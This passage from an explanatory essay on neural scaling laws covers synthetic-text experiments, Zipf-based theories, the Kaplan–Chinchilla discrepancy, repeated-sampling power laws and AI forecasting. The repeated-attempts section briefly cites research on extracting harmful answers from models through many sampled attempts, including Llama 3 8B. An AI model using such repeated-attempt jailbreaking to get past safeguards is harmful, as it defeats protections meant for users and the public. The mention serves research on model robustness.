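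| 50,000 nodes, 2 million links | No | 2.44 | 1.36 |

Adding a power law to the node frequencies hardly changed the data exponent, while using a bigger graph with more links per node nearly doubled it. The first result counts somewhat against theories in which scaling laws are inherited from a power law in the data, although the added power law was mild, with node frequency roughly proportional to the inverse square root of rank. The second result counts somewhat against the expectation that generic mechanisms give the same exponents everywhere.

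### Is this the random typing of loss curves?

Miller's monkey showed that Zipf's curve doesn't require least effort, and its derivation gave roughly the right exponent. The random walks similarly show that a good power-law fit to the loss doesn't require a power law in the data, so such a fit is weak evidence that a text's own power laws are responsible. However, they don't come with a comparable derivation of the exponent.

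The random walk's exponents don't match those for text. Barkeshli and colleagues trained the same kind of network with similar settings on real web pages and got 0.50 for parameters and 0.41 for data. Ferrer-i-Cancho and Elvevåg rejected random typing because its output didn't match real books in detail, and by that standard a random walk is a poor model of learning from text. The random walk also isn't a clear case of Liu and Gore's universality class, since its data exponent is about twice their 1/3.

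The networks also had only 98,392 probabilities to learn, whereas nobody has found a limit to what can be learned from English. A curve approaching such a limit can look like a power law for a while. Barkeshli and colleagues compared the power law only with an exponential. A stretched exponential or a curve with a bend might have fit the data equally well.

I worry less about the networks' small size than might seem warranted, because they behave much like large networks on real text.

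Two-layer networks that read only 100 tokens at a time gave a parameter exponent of 0.35, the same as the refitted Chinchilla value. The best way to use extra compute in these runs was to divide it almost evenly between parameters and data, as Hoffmann and colleagues had advised. When Barkeshli and colleagues left the token embeddings out of the parameter count, the same runs gave a split close to the one Kaplan and colleagues had recommended.

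Barkeshli and colleagues conclude that scaling laws are a broad feature of sequence learning. That is reasonable for the general shape of the curve. But the random-graph results depended more on careful searches over training settings than the text results did, and the exponents varied so much that these cases may share only the shape.

### From word pairs to real text

The same researchers then built a series of texts between a random walk and English. The simplest used a table of which token follows which in a collection of educational web pages. They dropped pairs that occurred five times or fewer, which left about 33 million, and generated text by drawing each token from the entries for the one before it. For the next steps, they trained transformers with one or two layers on the web pages and had them generate text. The last step was the web pages themselves. Two-layer networks then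 learned from each text under the same settings:

| Training text | Estimated entropy, nats per token | Parameter exponent | Data exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word pairs | 5.40 | 0.98 ± 0.10 | 0.55 ± 0.05 |
| Written by a one-layer transformer | 4.04 | 0.55 ± 0.06 | 0.47 ± 0.06 |
| Written by a two-layer transformer | 3.81 | 0.50 ± 0.09 | 0.46 ± 0.05 |
| Real web pages | 3.18 | 0.50 ± 0.13 | 0.41 ± 0.09 |

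The ranges are standard deviations across the separate fits. Nearly all of the fall in the parameter exponent happens in the first step, when the text starts to depend on more than one earlier token. The later differences are well within the errors, although Barkeshli and colleagues describe a steady fall as the text becomes more complex. The data exponent stays near 0.5 and may drift down slightly.

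The parameter exponent therefore depends on the data, which counts against a strict form of universality. The data exponent is harder to interpret because pair frequencies in the word-pair text follow a power law with a bend in it. The rarest pairs in the table occur about six times in 10 billion tokens, so a learner would need more than a billion tokens to expect to see each of them once. Hutter's explanation, in which loss falls as the learner encounters rarer and rarer items, could account for the data exponent of 0.55.

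The parameter exponent also depends on how the networks are trained. For real text, it was 0.50 with a rule that adjusts starting weights and learning rates to the network's width, and 0.35 with the standard method. The batch size and the length of the training sequences also differed, so the rule may not explain the whole gap, but the gap is larger than any between the last three rows of the table.

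The standard runs also provide a rough test of the claim that loss falls as 1/width. The models have two layers and 50,257 possible tokens, so most of their parameters are in the token embeddings, and the parameter count grows not much faster than the width. Between widths of 64 and 2,048, a loss proportional to 1/width would give a parameter exponent of about 0.84, more than twice the measured 0.35. The gap is large, but it doesn't refute the theory, because the curve would also flatten if the wide networks needed more training.

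### Changing how often things occur

In *Effective Frontiers*, Zou, Gong and colleagues (2026) varied the power law in the data directly. Their theory is close to the skills theory of Michaud and colleagues. If the frequencies of the patterns to be learned fall as rank to the power −z, the data exponent should be (z − 1)/z, which is Hutter's formula in different notation.

They tested it with 1,000 tokens and a network that only had to output whichever token it received:

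| Zipf exponent z | Predicted data exponent | Measured data exponent |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 0.231 | 0.240 |
| 1.5 | 0.333 | 0.340 |
| 1.7 | 0.412 | 0.430 |
| 1.9 | 0.474 | 0.490 |
| 2.1 | 0.524 | 0.550 |

For z = 1.3, the agreement is closer than it should be. The largest data set had 100,000 examples, in which even the rarest token should occur three or four times. If one example were enough to learn a token, almost nothing would be left to learn, and the error would be several hundred times smaller than with the smallest data set, which had 1,000 examples. An exponent of 0.24 means that it was only three times smaller. The derivation also covers learners that need several examples of each token. That would delay the drop in error but not prevent it, because there were only 1,000 tokens and the predicted exponents assume an unlimited number.

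So the networks apparently failed to learn many tokens that they had seen. Each network made ten passes over its data, so larger data sets also meant more training steps, and slow training may account for part of the slope. The results show that changing the frequencies can change the exponent, at least when the task consists of separate, unrelated items, but they don't show that text is such a task.

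Board games are a less artificial case. The program AlphaZero learns games such as chess and Go by playing against itself, and its playing strength grows as a power of its network's size. Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, counted how often each board position came up in AlphaZero's games of Connect Four and Pentago. The counts followed Zipf's law with exponents of about 0.8 to 1.0.

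Random moves gave a similar curve, so Zipf's law among positions is not evidence of strategy. The explanation is the same as for random typing, with moves in place of letters. In an idealised game with the same number of options at every turn, the curve is a staircase like Miller's. The rules of real games smooth out the steps.

The frequencies did seem to affect what the networks learned. In Connect Four, the networks predicted the winner more accurately from common positions than from rare ones, even though common positions come early in the game and are much harder to solve. A conventional solver's computing time falls exponentially with frequency rank. This is good evidence that networks learn common things first. But the error rose smoothly with rank, whereas the simplest form of the skills theory has a sharp boundary between what a network has learned and what it hasn't.

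To connect the frequencies with the scaling exponent, Neumann and Gros varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random play is. Lowering it made play more repetitive and changed both the Zipf exponent and the exponent for network size. They call this effect strictly causal because the moves chosen did not get worse in the range where the Zipf exponent changed.

That conclusion is too strong, because Neumann and Gros changed the temperature only when the trained networks played, so the training data stayed the same. The experiment shows that measured scaling depends on the positions that come up in the test, but it can't show that training on a different distribution of positions would have produced a different exponent. The skills theory also predicts that the size exponent equals the Zipf exponent minus 1, which would make it zero or negative here. That relation is a straight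 line, but Neumann and Gros found a curve.

In two other games, Oware and Checkers, strength grew with network size up to a point and then fell. Both games remove pieces from the board, so many matches end in the same few trivial positions, which are among the most common positions of all. In Oware, the larger networks predicted endings better and openings worse. During training, the largest network improved on openings and then lost some of that improvement. Neumann and Gros suggest that the unusual position frequencies caused the decline in strength. But removing late positions from the training data did not eliminate the decline, so this explanation is at best incomplete.

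### Predicting the exponent from the text

Researchers can't adjust the Zipf exponent of English, but they can measure other properties of a text and ask what exponent those properties imply. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) does this with two properties that concern the distance between tokens instead of word frequency.

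The first is how quickly the entropy of the next token falls as a reader sees more of the preceding text. They assume that the gap between this entropy and its limit shrinks as n^(−γ), where n is the number of preceding tokens. The second is how quickly the correlation between tokens weakens with distance. For tokens n places apart, its strength falls as n^(−β).

A model can use a correlation only if its training data are sufficient to distinguish it from chance. In a sample of D tokens, chance fluctuations are proportional to D^(−1/2), so the correlation at distance n becomes visible when n^(−β) exceeds that, or when D is larger than about n^(2β). Turned round, D tokens allow a model to look back about D^(1/(2β)) places. If the model makes good use of everything within that distance, its excess loss is whatever the more distant tokens could have told it, and

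excess loss ∝ D^(−γ/(2β))

For TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by language models, they measured γ = 0.325 and β = 0.88. Doubling the span of context therefore takes 2^1.76, or 3.4, times as much text and removes 20% of the excess loss, which gives a data exponent of 0.185. For WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, γ = 0.265 and β = 0.94 give an exponent of 0.141. As in Miller's derivation, the exponent comes from two rates and the elimination of a length, which here is the span of context.

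The formula has no constant that Cagnetta and colleagues could adjust to fit the loss curves, so this is a much harder test than any in the last two sections. They did make choices in the measurements. Sequences of more than a few tokens are too varied to count, so they estimated entropy from the losses of trained models, after checking that several types of network gave similar values. For WikiText, only the first three points of the entropy curve had settled enough to use. The correlations in WikiText follow one power law up to about 32 tokens and another beyond that, and the team used the first.

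They then trained a separate model on each amount of data and compared the slopes:

| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted exponent, with standard error | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
| Measured, first 5 points (95% interval) | 0.177 to 0.195 | 0.132 to 0.155 |
| Measured, first 8 points (95% interval) | 0.173 to 0.185 | 0.147 to 0.161 |
| Measured, first 12 points (95% interval) | 0.149 to 0.175 | – |

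The predictions are good and in the right order. With eight points, the measured intervals for the two texts don't overlap, so in this range the exponent depends on the text. A theory with one exponent for all text can't explain that. But two texts are a very small sample, and the TinyStories exponent falls as the fit includes more data. Cagnetta and colleagues expect such a fall once models can use their full context, but an irreducible loss omitted from the fit would have the same effect.

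Their second test is a scaling collapse. They plotted the loss separately for predictions based on n = 1, 2, 3 and more preceding tokens, which gave quite different curves. According to the theory, the curves should coincide when each loss is multiplied by n^γ and the amount of data is divided by n^(2β). On both texts, the rescaled curves roughly coincided. This is stronger evidence than a matching slope, because many curves have to line up using exponents measured beforehand. Judging by eye, they found that the match on TinyStories got worse when β went outside its margin of error or γ went outside the range 0.31 to 0.34.

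A Llama-style model trained on TinyStories was an exception. Its curves lined up best with β between 0.6 and 0.7, well below the measured 0.88. A β of 0.65 would imply a data exponent of 0.25, yet the model's loss curve was compatible with 0.185. Cagnetta and colleagues do not explain the mismatch. The result suggests that a loss curve can have the predicted slope even when the details behind the prediction are wrong.

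The theory also depends on models quickly learning to use the context within their reach. If they learn slowly, the speed of that learning sets the exponent instead. For contexts of up to 12 tokens, Cagnetta and colleagues found that the remaining loss fell faster than the overall curve, as the theory requires.

These results cover a span of a few tens of tokens, or a few sentences, which is the most context a model can learn to use from the largest data sets tested. With the TinyStories exponents, 10,000 times as much data would extend a 30-token reach to about 5,600 tokens. Nobody has shown that the same power laws hold over that distance, and in WikiText the correlations already change slope at about 32 tokens.

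### Why the data exponents disagree

These experiments leave the literature with data exponents for text that range from 0.095 to 0.55:

| Source | Text or runs | Irreducible loss in the fit | Data exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | Web text | No | 0.095 |
| Cagnetta and colleagues | WikiText | No | 0.141 predicted, similar measured |
| Cagnetta and colleagues | TinyStories | No | 0.185 predicted, similar measured |
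| Hoffmann and colleagues | Chinchilla | Yes | 0.28 |
| Liu and Gore | Pythia, four models | Yes | 0.31 to 0.37, for training time |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | Chinchilla | Yes | 0.37 |
| Barkeshli and colleagues | Chinchilla, one curve per model size | Yes | 0.41 on average |
| Barkeshli and colleagues | Educational web pages, two or four layers | Yes | 0.36 to 0.55 |

Every fit without an irreducible loss term gives an exponent below 0.2, and every fit with one gives an exponent above 0.25. Omitting the term lowers the fitted exponent, so part of the disagreement probably comes from the fitting method rather than the text. Cagnetta and colleagues state their theory for excess loss, but they fitted straight lines to total loss on logarithmic axes, both for the learning curves and for γ.

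The predicted and measured exponents might still agree after a correction for the loss floor. If the excess loss were about the same share of the total in both fits, both exponents would be too low by the same factor. For example, if the floor were half the total loss, the predicted and measured exponents for TinyStories would both be 0.37 after the correction. The theory would then be right about the mechanism, and its conflict with the Chinchilla fits would largely disappear.

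"Data" also means different things in these studies. Cagnetta and colleagues tuned each model to get the lowest loss it could from a fixed set of text, so that neither model size nor training time limited the result. In the other recent fits, models were trained on each text once, so more data also meant more training steps. Liu and Gore derive an exponent of 1/3 for training time, which applies to data only when each text is used once. Their exponent and the one Cagnetta and colleagues found can both be correct, because they describe different limits.

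The values near 0.5 come from shallow networks, and the fitting method doesn't explain them. When Barkeshli and colleagues fitted the ordinary Chinchilla formula to their two-layer runs, they still got 0.50, but they offer no theory for that number.

Liu and Gore would assign the low values to early training, before a model's predictions become peaked, and 1/3 to later training. But if both limits apply to the same run, the exponent should fall as the data grows, whereas their explanation requires it to rise. The excess loss is then the sum of a term in D^(−0.185) and a term in D^(−1/3), and the second term shrinks faster, so the first dominates when D is large. The combined exponent is 0.26 where the terms are equal and 0.22 with a thousand times more data, and it continues to fall towards 0.185.

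Their proposal can work only if the limit on how much preceding text a model can use stops mattering later in training. That is possible, since Cagnetta and colleagues mention artificial data on which another type of network, with a structure better suited to the data, learns faster than the limit allows. But nobody has shown that transformers can do the same on text. The low exponents also come from the final losses of separate models, each trained on a different amount of text, not from early checkpoints of long runs.

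An experiment could settle the matter by using artificial texts whose entropy researchers can calculate, so they don't have to estimate the floor. Artificial grammars already let researchers set γ and β independently. One text might have a predicted exponent of 0.15 and another 0.45, both with sharply peaked next-token probabilities, as the softmax theory requires. Researchers would train the same network on each text, once in a single pass and once with as many passes as it needed, while recording how peaked its predictions became.

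If the text sets the exponent, the single-pass curves should end up with different slopes. If softmax sets it, both should end up with an exponent of 1/3. The text with the predicted exponent of 0.15 matters most because its curve must become steeper as the predictions sharpen if Liu and Gore's proposal is right, but flatter if both limits apply throughout.

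## What forecasts gain from knowing the mechanism

A forecaster who only wants to predict the loss of the next, larger model may not need to know which theory is right. If excess loss has followed one curve through a large increase in compute, it will probably follow it for a while longer, whatever the cause.

### Forecasting a loss before the run

The best tests are forecasts published in advance, because researchers can't choose the formula after seeing the result. Marin, a project that develops language models in the open, published such a forecast for a model with 25 billion parameters and 600 billion training tokens. According to Marin's *About Delphi*, a scaling law predicted the final loss to within 0.2%, using 1/300 of the compute needed to train the model.

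Most of the loss is irreducible, so an error of 0.2% in the total is a larger percentage of the excess loss. For a model of this size, the refitted Chinchilla formula gives a loss of about 2.04 nats, of which 0.22 is excess. Marin used different text, but if its figures were similar, the error would be about 2% of the excess. The forecast was still very good, because the same formula gives a loss of about 2.42 nats with 300 times less compute, so on these figures the forecast predicted a drop of nearly 0.4 nats to within about 0.004.

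*Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, May 2026) describes another test. The team forecast a loss of 2.252 for a model that uses 16 billion of its 129 billion parameters for any one token. The model did better than forecast, with a lower final loss, but the difference is still a forecast error.

Both forecasts needed a formula but no theory of why loss falls. The choice of formula matters more as the extrapolation gets longer. *Skaling* also tests its formula, which lets model size and data interact, on a new set of 134 runs. The Chinchilla formula had an R² of 0.992 on held-out runs within the fitted range. On three runs with about ten times the compute of any in the set, its average error was 5.17%, compared with 0.70% for the new formula. When both formulas were fitted only to runs with small models or little data, the error was 14.63% for the Chinchilla formula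 and 1.15% for the new one.

The new formula came from a measurement rather than a theory of learning. In the Chinchilla formula, the benefit of extra data is the same for small and large models. The researchers used a grid of losses to estimate how that benefit changes with model size, and found that larger models generally gain more. Like the Chinchilla formula, Liu and Gore's formula is a sum of separate terms for size and data. They expect interactions between the terms to matter less at large scale, which long extrapolations can test.

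The small runs also have to be well tuned. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained models with 4 million to 34 million parameters, using randomly chosen training settings. No scaling law was visible when they used the best of 4 settings at each size, but with the best of 256 the law was accurate even for somewhat larger models. Separate fits that agreed near the data still diverged farther from it, because their estimates of the irreducible loss varied widely.

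This affected their comparison of two transformer designs. The designs differ in whether the layers that keep the network's internal signals at a steady scale come before or after each main step. The "after" design eventually came out ahead if each design had its own irreducible loss in the fit, but the "before" design stayed ahead if both shared one. In theory, the irreducible loss depends on the text and not on the network, so a shared value is the better assumption unless one design has a limit that scaling up can't remove.

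### How much the exponent matters

The text-based theory of Cagnetta and colleagues gives data exponents of 0.14 for WikiText and 0.185 for TinyStories, while Liu and Gore's softmax theory gives 1/3. If data are the only limit, these imply quite different returns:

| Data exponent | Cut in excess loss from 10 times the data | Cut from 1,000 times the data | Data needed to halve excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|
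| 0.14 | 28% | 62% | 141 times as much |
| 0.185 | 35% | 72% | 42 times as much |
| 1/3 | 54% | 90% | 8 times as much |

The lower two exponents may be underestimates because their fits left out the irreducible loss. A forecaster with enough runs can also measure the exponent directly. The mechanism matters if the exponent might change beyond the largest run.

Even then, the error in total loss may be small. Suppose the data term is 0.1 nats of a total loss of 2 nats, and half of it falls with an exponent of 0.185 and half with 1/3. The data term's current exponent is then 0.26. Extrapolating with that exponent to 1,000 times the data gives a data term of 0.017 nats, while the true value would be 0.019. The difference is a tenth of a percent of the total loss, too small for most forecasters to care about. The same uncertainty matters much more to someone deciding how much data to buy, because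 the amount needed for a given improvement depends heavily on the exponent.

### When fresh text runs out

The theories also differ on what happens when developers run out of new text. In Cagnetta and colleagues' theory, the limit is the amount of unique text, while Liu and Gore think that the number of training steps limits pre-training and that reusing text may therefore help.

Suppose a developer has 10 trillion tokens of text and enough compute to train on 80 trillion. If the number of training steps is the limit, eight passes over the text work as well as one pass over 80 trillion fresh tokens, and the part of the loss due to limited training falls by half. If unique text is the limit and one pass has already taught the model all it can learn from the 10 trillion tokens, the other seven passes don't lower the loss. With the TinyStories exponent, eight times as much fresh text would cut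 the excess loss by 32%.

Liu and Gore add that the text must already be large and varied enough, but they don't say how much is enough. There must be some limit to reuse, because even the carefully tuned models in Cagnetta and colleagues' experiments had higher losses when they had less text. In practice, a developer needs to know how many passes they can make before reaching that limit.

Both theories would fit the curves from ordinary single-pass training runs equally well, because data and steps increase together in those runs. Forecasters need to either know which theory is right or have runs that vary data and steps separately.

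Liu and Gore's theory also makes possible a forecast that a simple fit of loss against data doesn't. Once researchers have measured the coefficient of the time term, they should be able to predict the loss curve for a different learning-rate schedule by adding up that schedule's learning rates.

### Why Kaplan and Hoffmann gave different advice

Kaplan and colleagues found that the best model size grows as compute to the power 0.73, while Hoffmann and colleagues found a power of about 0.5. With 1,000 times the compute, the best model under the first rule has 155 times as many parameters and trains on 6.5 times as much data. Under the second, both increase about 32 times. Each group's power laws fitted its own results well. Lourie and colleagues note that developers undertrained early language models because of Kaplan's advice.

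Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, traced most of the disagreement to embedding parameters, the numbers that represent each token in the vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues had left these out of their parameter counts. The number of embedding parameters grows in proportion to the network's width, while the number of other parameters grows roughly as the cube of the width if the network's shape stays the same.

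For example, if the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens and networks are 64 times as wide as they are deep, a network of width 64 has 3.2 million embedding parameters and about 49,000 other parameters. At a width of 512, there are about 25 million of each. At a width of 4,096, there are 205 million embedding parameters and 12.9 billion others. Between the first two networks, the count without embeddings grows 512-fold, while the full count grows only 16-fold. Leaving out embeddings therefore makes the best model size appear to grow much faster, but only among small models.

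Pearce and Song then used the Chinchilla formula to simulate losses for 20 models in Kaplan's size range. When they analysed these losses without counting embeddings, they got an exponent close to 0.73. So Kaplan's exponent can come from data that follow the Chinchilla formula exactly. The curve bends when embeddings are left out, and 0.73 describes only the part for smaller models. Someone who knew this would have expected the exponent to fall for larger models.

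Porian and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, trained new models and corrected one thing at a time. They started from Kaplan's exponent of 0.88, which is the value before an adjustment for batch size that gives 0.73:

| Set-up, with each change added to the last | Exponent of best model size | Growth in best size for 1,000 times the compute | R² |
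|---|---|---|---|
| Close to Kaplan's | About 0.88 | About 440-fold | – |
| Count the last layer's compute | 0.699 | 125-fold | 0.998 |
| Correct the warm-up | 0.603 | 64-fold | 0.994 |
| Tune the optimiser | 0.518 | 36-fold | 0.998 |

The last three fits are all excellent, yet their recommendations for model size differ by a factor of up to 3.5.

The warm-up is the early period of training in which the learning rate gradually rises. In Kaplan's set-up, it lasted 1.57 billion tokens. A model with 10 million parameters, trained on 20 tokens per parameter, would finish training before the warm-up ended. Small models therefore needed unusually large amounts of data to do well. This made the best model size come out too small at low compute, so it seemed to rise too steeply as compute increased.

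The two papers explain the gap somewhat differently. Pearce and Song explained nearly all of it by which parameters were counted and the small model sizes, while Porian and colleagues also needed to correct the training settings. Lourie and colleagues tried six ways of counting parameters and found that each gave a reasonable scaling law. Kaplan's count did too, but the problem came from using it to choose the size of much larger models.

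Researchers could resolve this disagreement by understanding how their own choices had affected the curve, without knowing whether loss follows skills, softmax or the statistics of language.

### Repeated attempts at the same problem

Researchers have found the mechanism behind at least one power law in AI performance. In 2024, Brown and others gave language models up to 10,000 attempts at each problem in a set of maths problems, counting a problem as solved if any attempt was correct. The negative natural logarithm of the average success rate, which nearly equals the failure rate when failures are rare, fell roughly as a power law in the number of attempts. Hughes and others found a similar curve for repeated attempts to make models comply with harmful requests.

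Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) point out in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* that this is surprising at first. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, the probability that it fails k times in a row is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially as k grows.

The power law comes from averaging over problems of different difficulty. Suppose that their values of p are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The average failure rate is then the integral of (1 − p)^k from p = 0 to p = 1. Writing q for 1 − p turns this into the integral of q^k from 0 to 1, which gives

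average failure after k attempts = 1/(k + 1)

For large k, this is a power law with an exponent of 1, although every single problem follows an exponential:

| Chance of success per attempt | Failure after 10 attempts | After 100 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | Practically 0 | Practically 0 |
| 0.1 | 35% | 0.003% | Practically 0 |
| 0.01 | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| Average, with chances spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 9.1% | 0.99% | 0.10% |

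After k attempts, the model has probably solved the problems with p well above 1/k and failed those with p well below it. If p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, about one problem in k has p below 1/k. The same reasoning applies to Hutter's memorising learner, with rare items in place of hard problems.

Schaeffer and colleagues prove more generally that if the density of problems near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b−1), the average failure rate after k attempts falls as k^(−b). Under mild conditions, the reverse is also true. The even spread has b = 1. A smaller b means more of the problems are very hard. With b = 0.3, ten times as many attempts only halve the average failure rate.

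In this case, if the attempts are independent, a power law shows how many very hard problems the set contains, but not why it contains them. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that benchmark designers deliberately choose problems of varied difficulty, and that researchers are more likely to notice and report curves that follow a power law.

The per-problem data also explained why one model, Llama 3 8B, was an exception. Attempts to get harmful answers from it succeeded faster than any power law would allow, because every request had worked within the permitted number of attempts and there was no group of very hard requests to slow the average down. The average curve alone would have shown that the model was different, but not why.

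Knowing the mechanism also improved forecasts. The usual method fits a line to the average failure rate on logarithmic axes. Schaeffer and colleagues instead estimated how p, the chance of solving a problem in one attempt, is distributed across problems, and calculated the curve from that distribution. A problem with no successes in 1,000 attempts probably has a p of no more than a few thousandths, but its exact value is unknown. Their method therefore chooses a distribution that puts the right share of problems in this lowest range.

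On artificial data with a known exponent, the method's relative error was about a tenth of the usual method's. The usual method needed 100 to 10,000 times as much compute to reach the same accuracy. The data came from distributions much like those the method assumes, which probably helped it, although it also did well when it assumed a somewhat different distribution. On real data, the two methods gave similar exponents when they used every attempt, so the main advantage is that the method needs less compute to reach a similar estimate.

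Neither method can easily allow for problems that the model will never solve. If 1% of the problems were impossible and the model's success rates per attempt on the rest were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average failure rate would be 10% after 10 attempts, 2% after 100 and 1.1% after 1,000. The curve would level off near 1%, but this would be hard to see coming from early data.

Knowing the mechanism was useful because researchers could measure each problem separately. In Michaud and colleagues' skills theory, many separate changes also produce a smooth average, but nobody has a reliable list of the skills to measure.

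Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that training loss may also be a sum of many terms that fall at different rates, with one power law dominating at large compute. This would justify leaving the smallest models out of a fit. But their formula also allows for terms that fall more slowly than any power law, and they treat these terms as constant. Over the measured range, such a term would look like irreducible loss even though it was still falling, so a forecaster would overestimate the irreducible loss.

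### From loss to performance on tasks

A correct loss forecast doesn't show what a model will be able to do. Suppose a task requires ten correct steps and errors are independent. If the model gets each step right 70% of the time, it completes the task 3% of the time. At 90% per step, it succeeds 35% of the time, and at 97%, 74%. Steady improvement in per-step accuracy can therefore look like a sudden jump in the task's success rate.

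*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had predicted task performance from loss. Only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably. On the others, performance got worse with scale, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, or was too noisy to show a clear trend.

That percentage applies to one set of experiments and one family of simple formulas, so it isn't a general rate of failure. Some irregular results also come from the experimental set-up. Performance on BoolQ, a reading test, showed no trend in one study because the models' losses covered too narrow a range, but it did show one in another study with a wider range. On a test of common sense, performance followed a clean curve in the study with the narrower range but rose and fell in the wider one.

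The text used to measure loss matters too. Two groups of models, trained on different collections of web text, took the same question-answering test. One group seemed to score higher at a given loss when the researchers measured loss on web text, but the other seemed to score higher when they measured it on computer code.

Loss predicts task performance better when the training text stays the same. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie and colleagues found that models of both transformer designs performed similarly on several simple tasks when their losses were equal. A forecaster can therefore use loss to compare designs trained on the same text, but needs other evidence to compare training texts.

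Forecasting task performance doesn't always require knowing the mechanism either. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a neural network to predict how a language model's accuracy will change, based on its earlier accuracy and its losses on individual tokens. Across 66 tasks, the average error was 1.99%, 44% lower than with the usual formulas. The network is given data from the early part of each model's training, so this is an easier problem than predicting the abilities of a model whose training hasn't started.

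### How well people have forecast AI abilities

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared forecasts with what happened over the past 18 months and found that most forecasters had expected too little progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated it the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

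Todd's forecasts were higher than most. On a forecasting panel in August 2025, he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, by the end of 2026. The score reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve an open problem like those on the Millennium Prize list in about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

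Some forecasts were about right. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and he counts that as correct. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a median forecast of 40% for FrontierMath at the end of 2025, against a result of 40.7%. Forecasts for several other tests were fairly close, although the median for Cybench, a test of hacking skills, was 20 percentage points too low.

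Loss curves could not have prevented most of these errors. Todd lists four sources of progress: pre-training, reinforcement learning, extra computation when a model is answering, and software that lets models act as agents. The Chinchilla formula covers only the first. Forecasters could not have used the correct data exponent to predict how quickly developers would improve the other three.

Todd gives two reasons for his errors. He didn't appreciate that a rise from 2% to 4% on a test can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. He also didn't know whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so his forecasts were often halfway between the old trend and the new one.

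Choosing the right scale doesn't solve the second problem. Suppose a forecaster measures progress in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, and extends the 2025 trend in FrontierMath scores by nine months. Epoch AI gives the starting score as 2% before OpenAI announced its o3 model and 24% afterward. Starting from 2%, the trend gives about 90% for September 2026, close to the actual 94%, but starting from 24% it gives about 55%. The two forecasts use the same method and end-of-2025 result, and differ only in whether o3 counts as part of the trend or as its starting point. To choose between them, the forecaster would have needed to know why progress had sped up.
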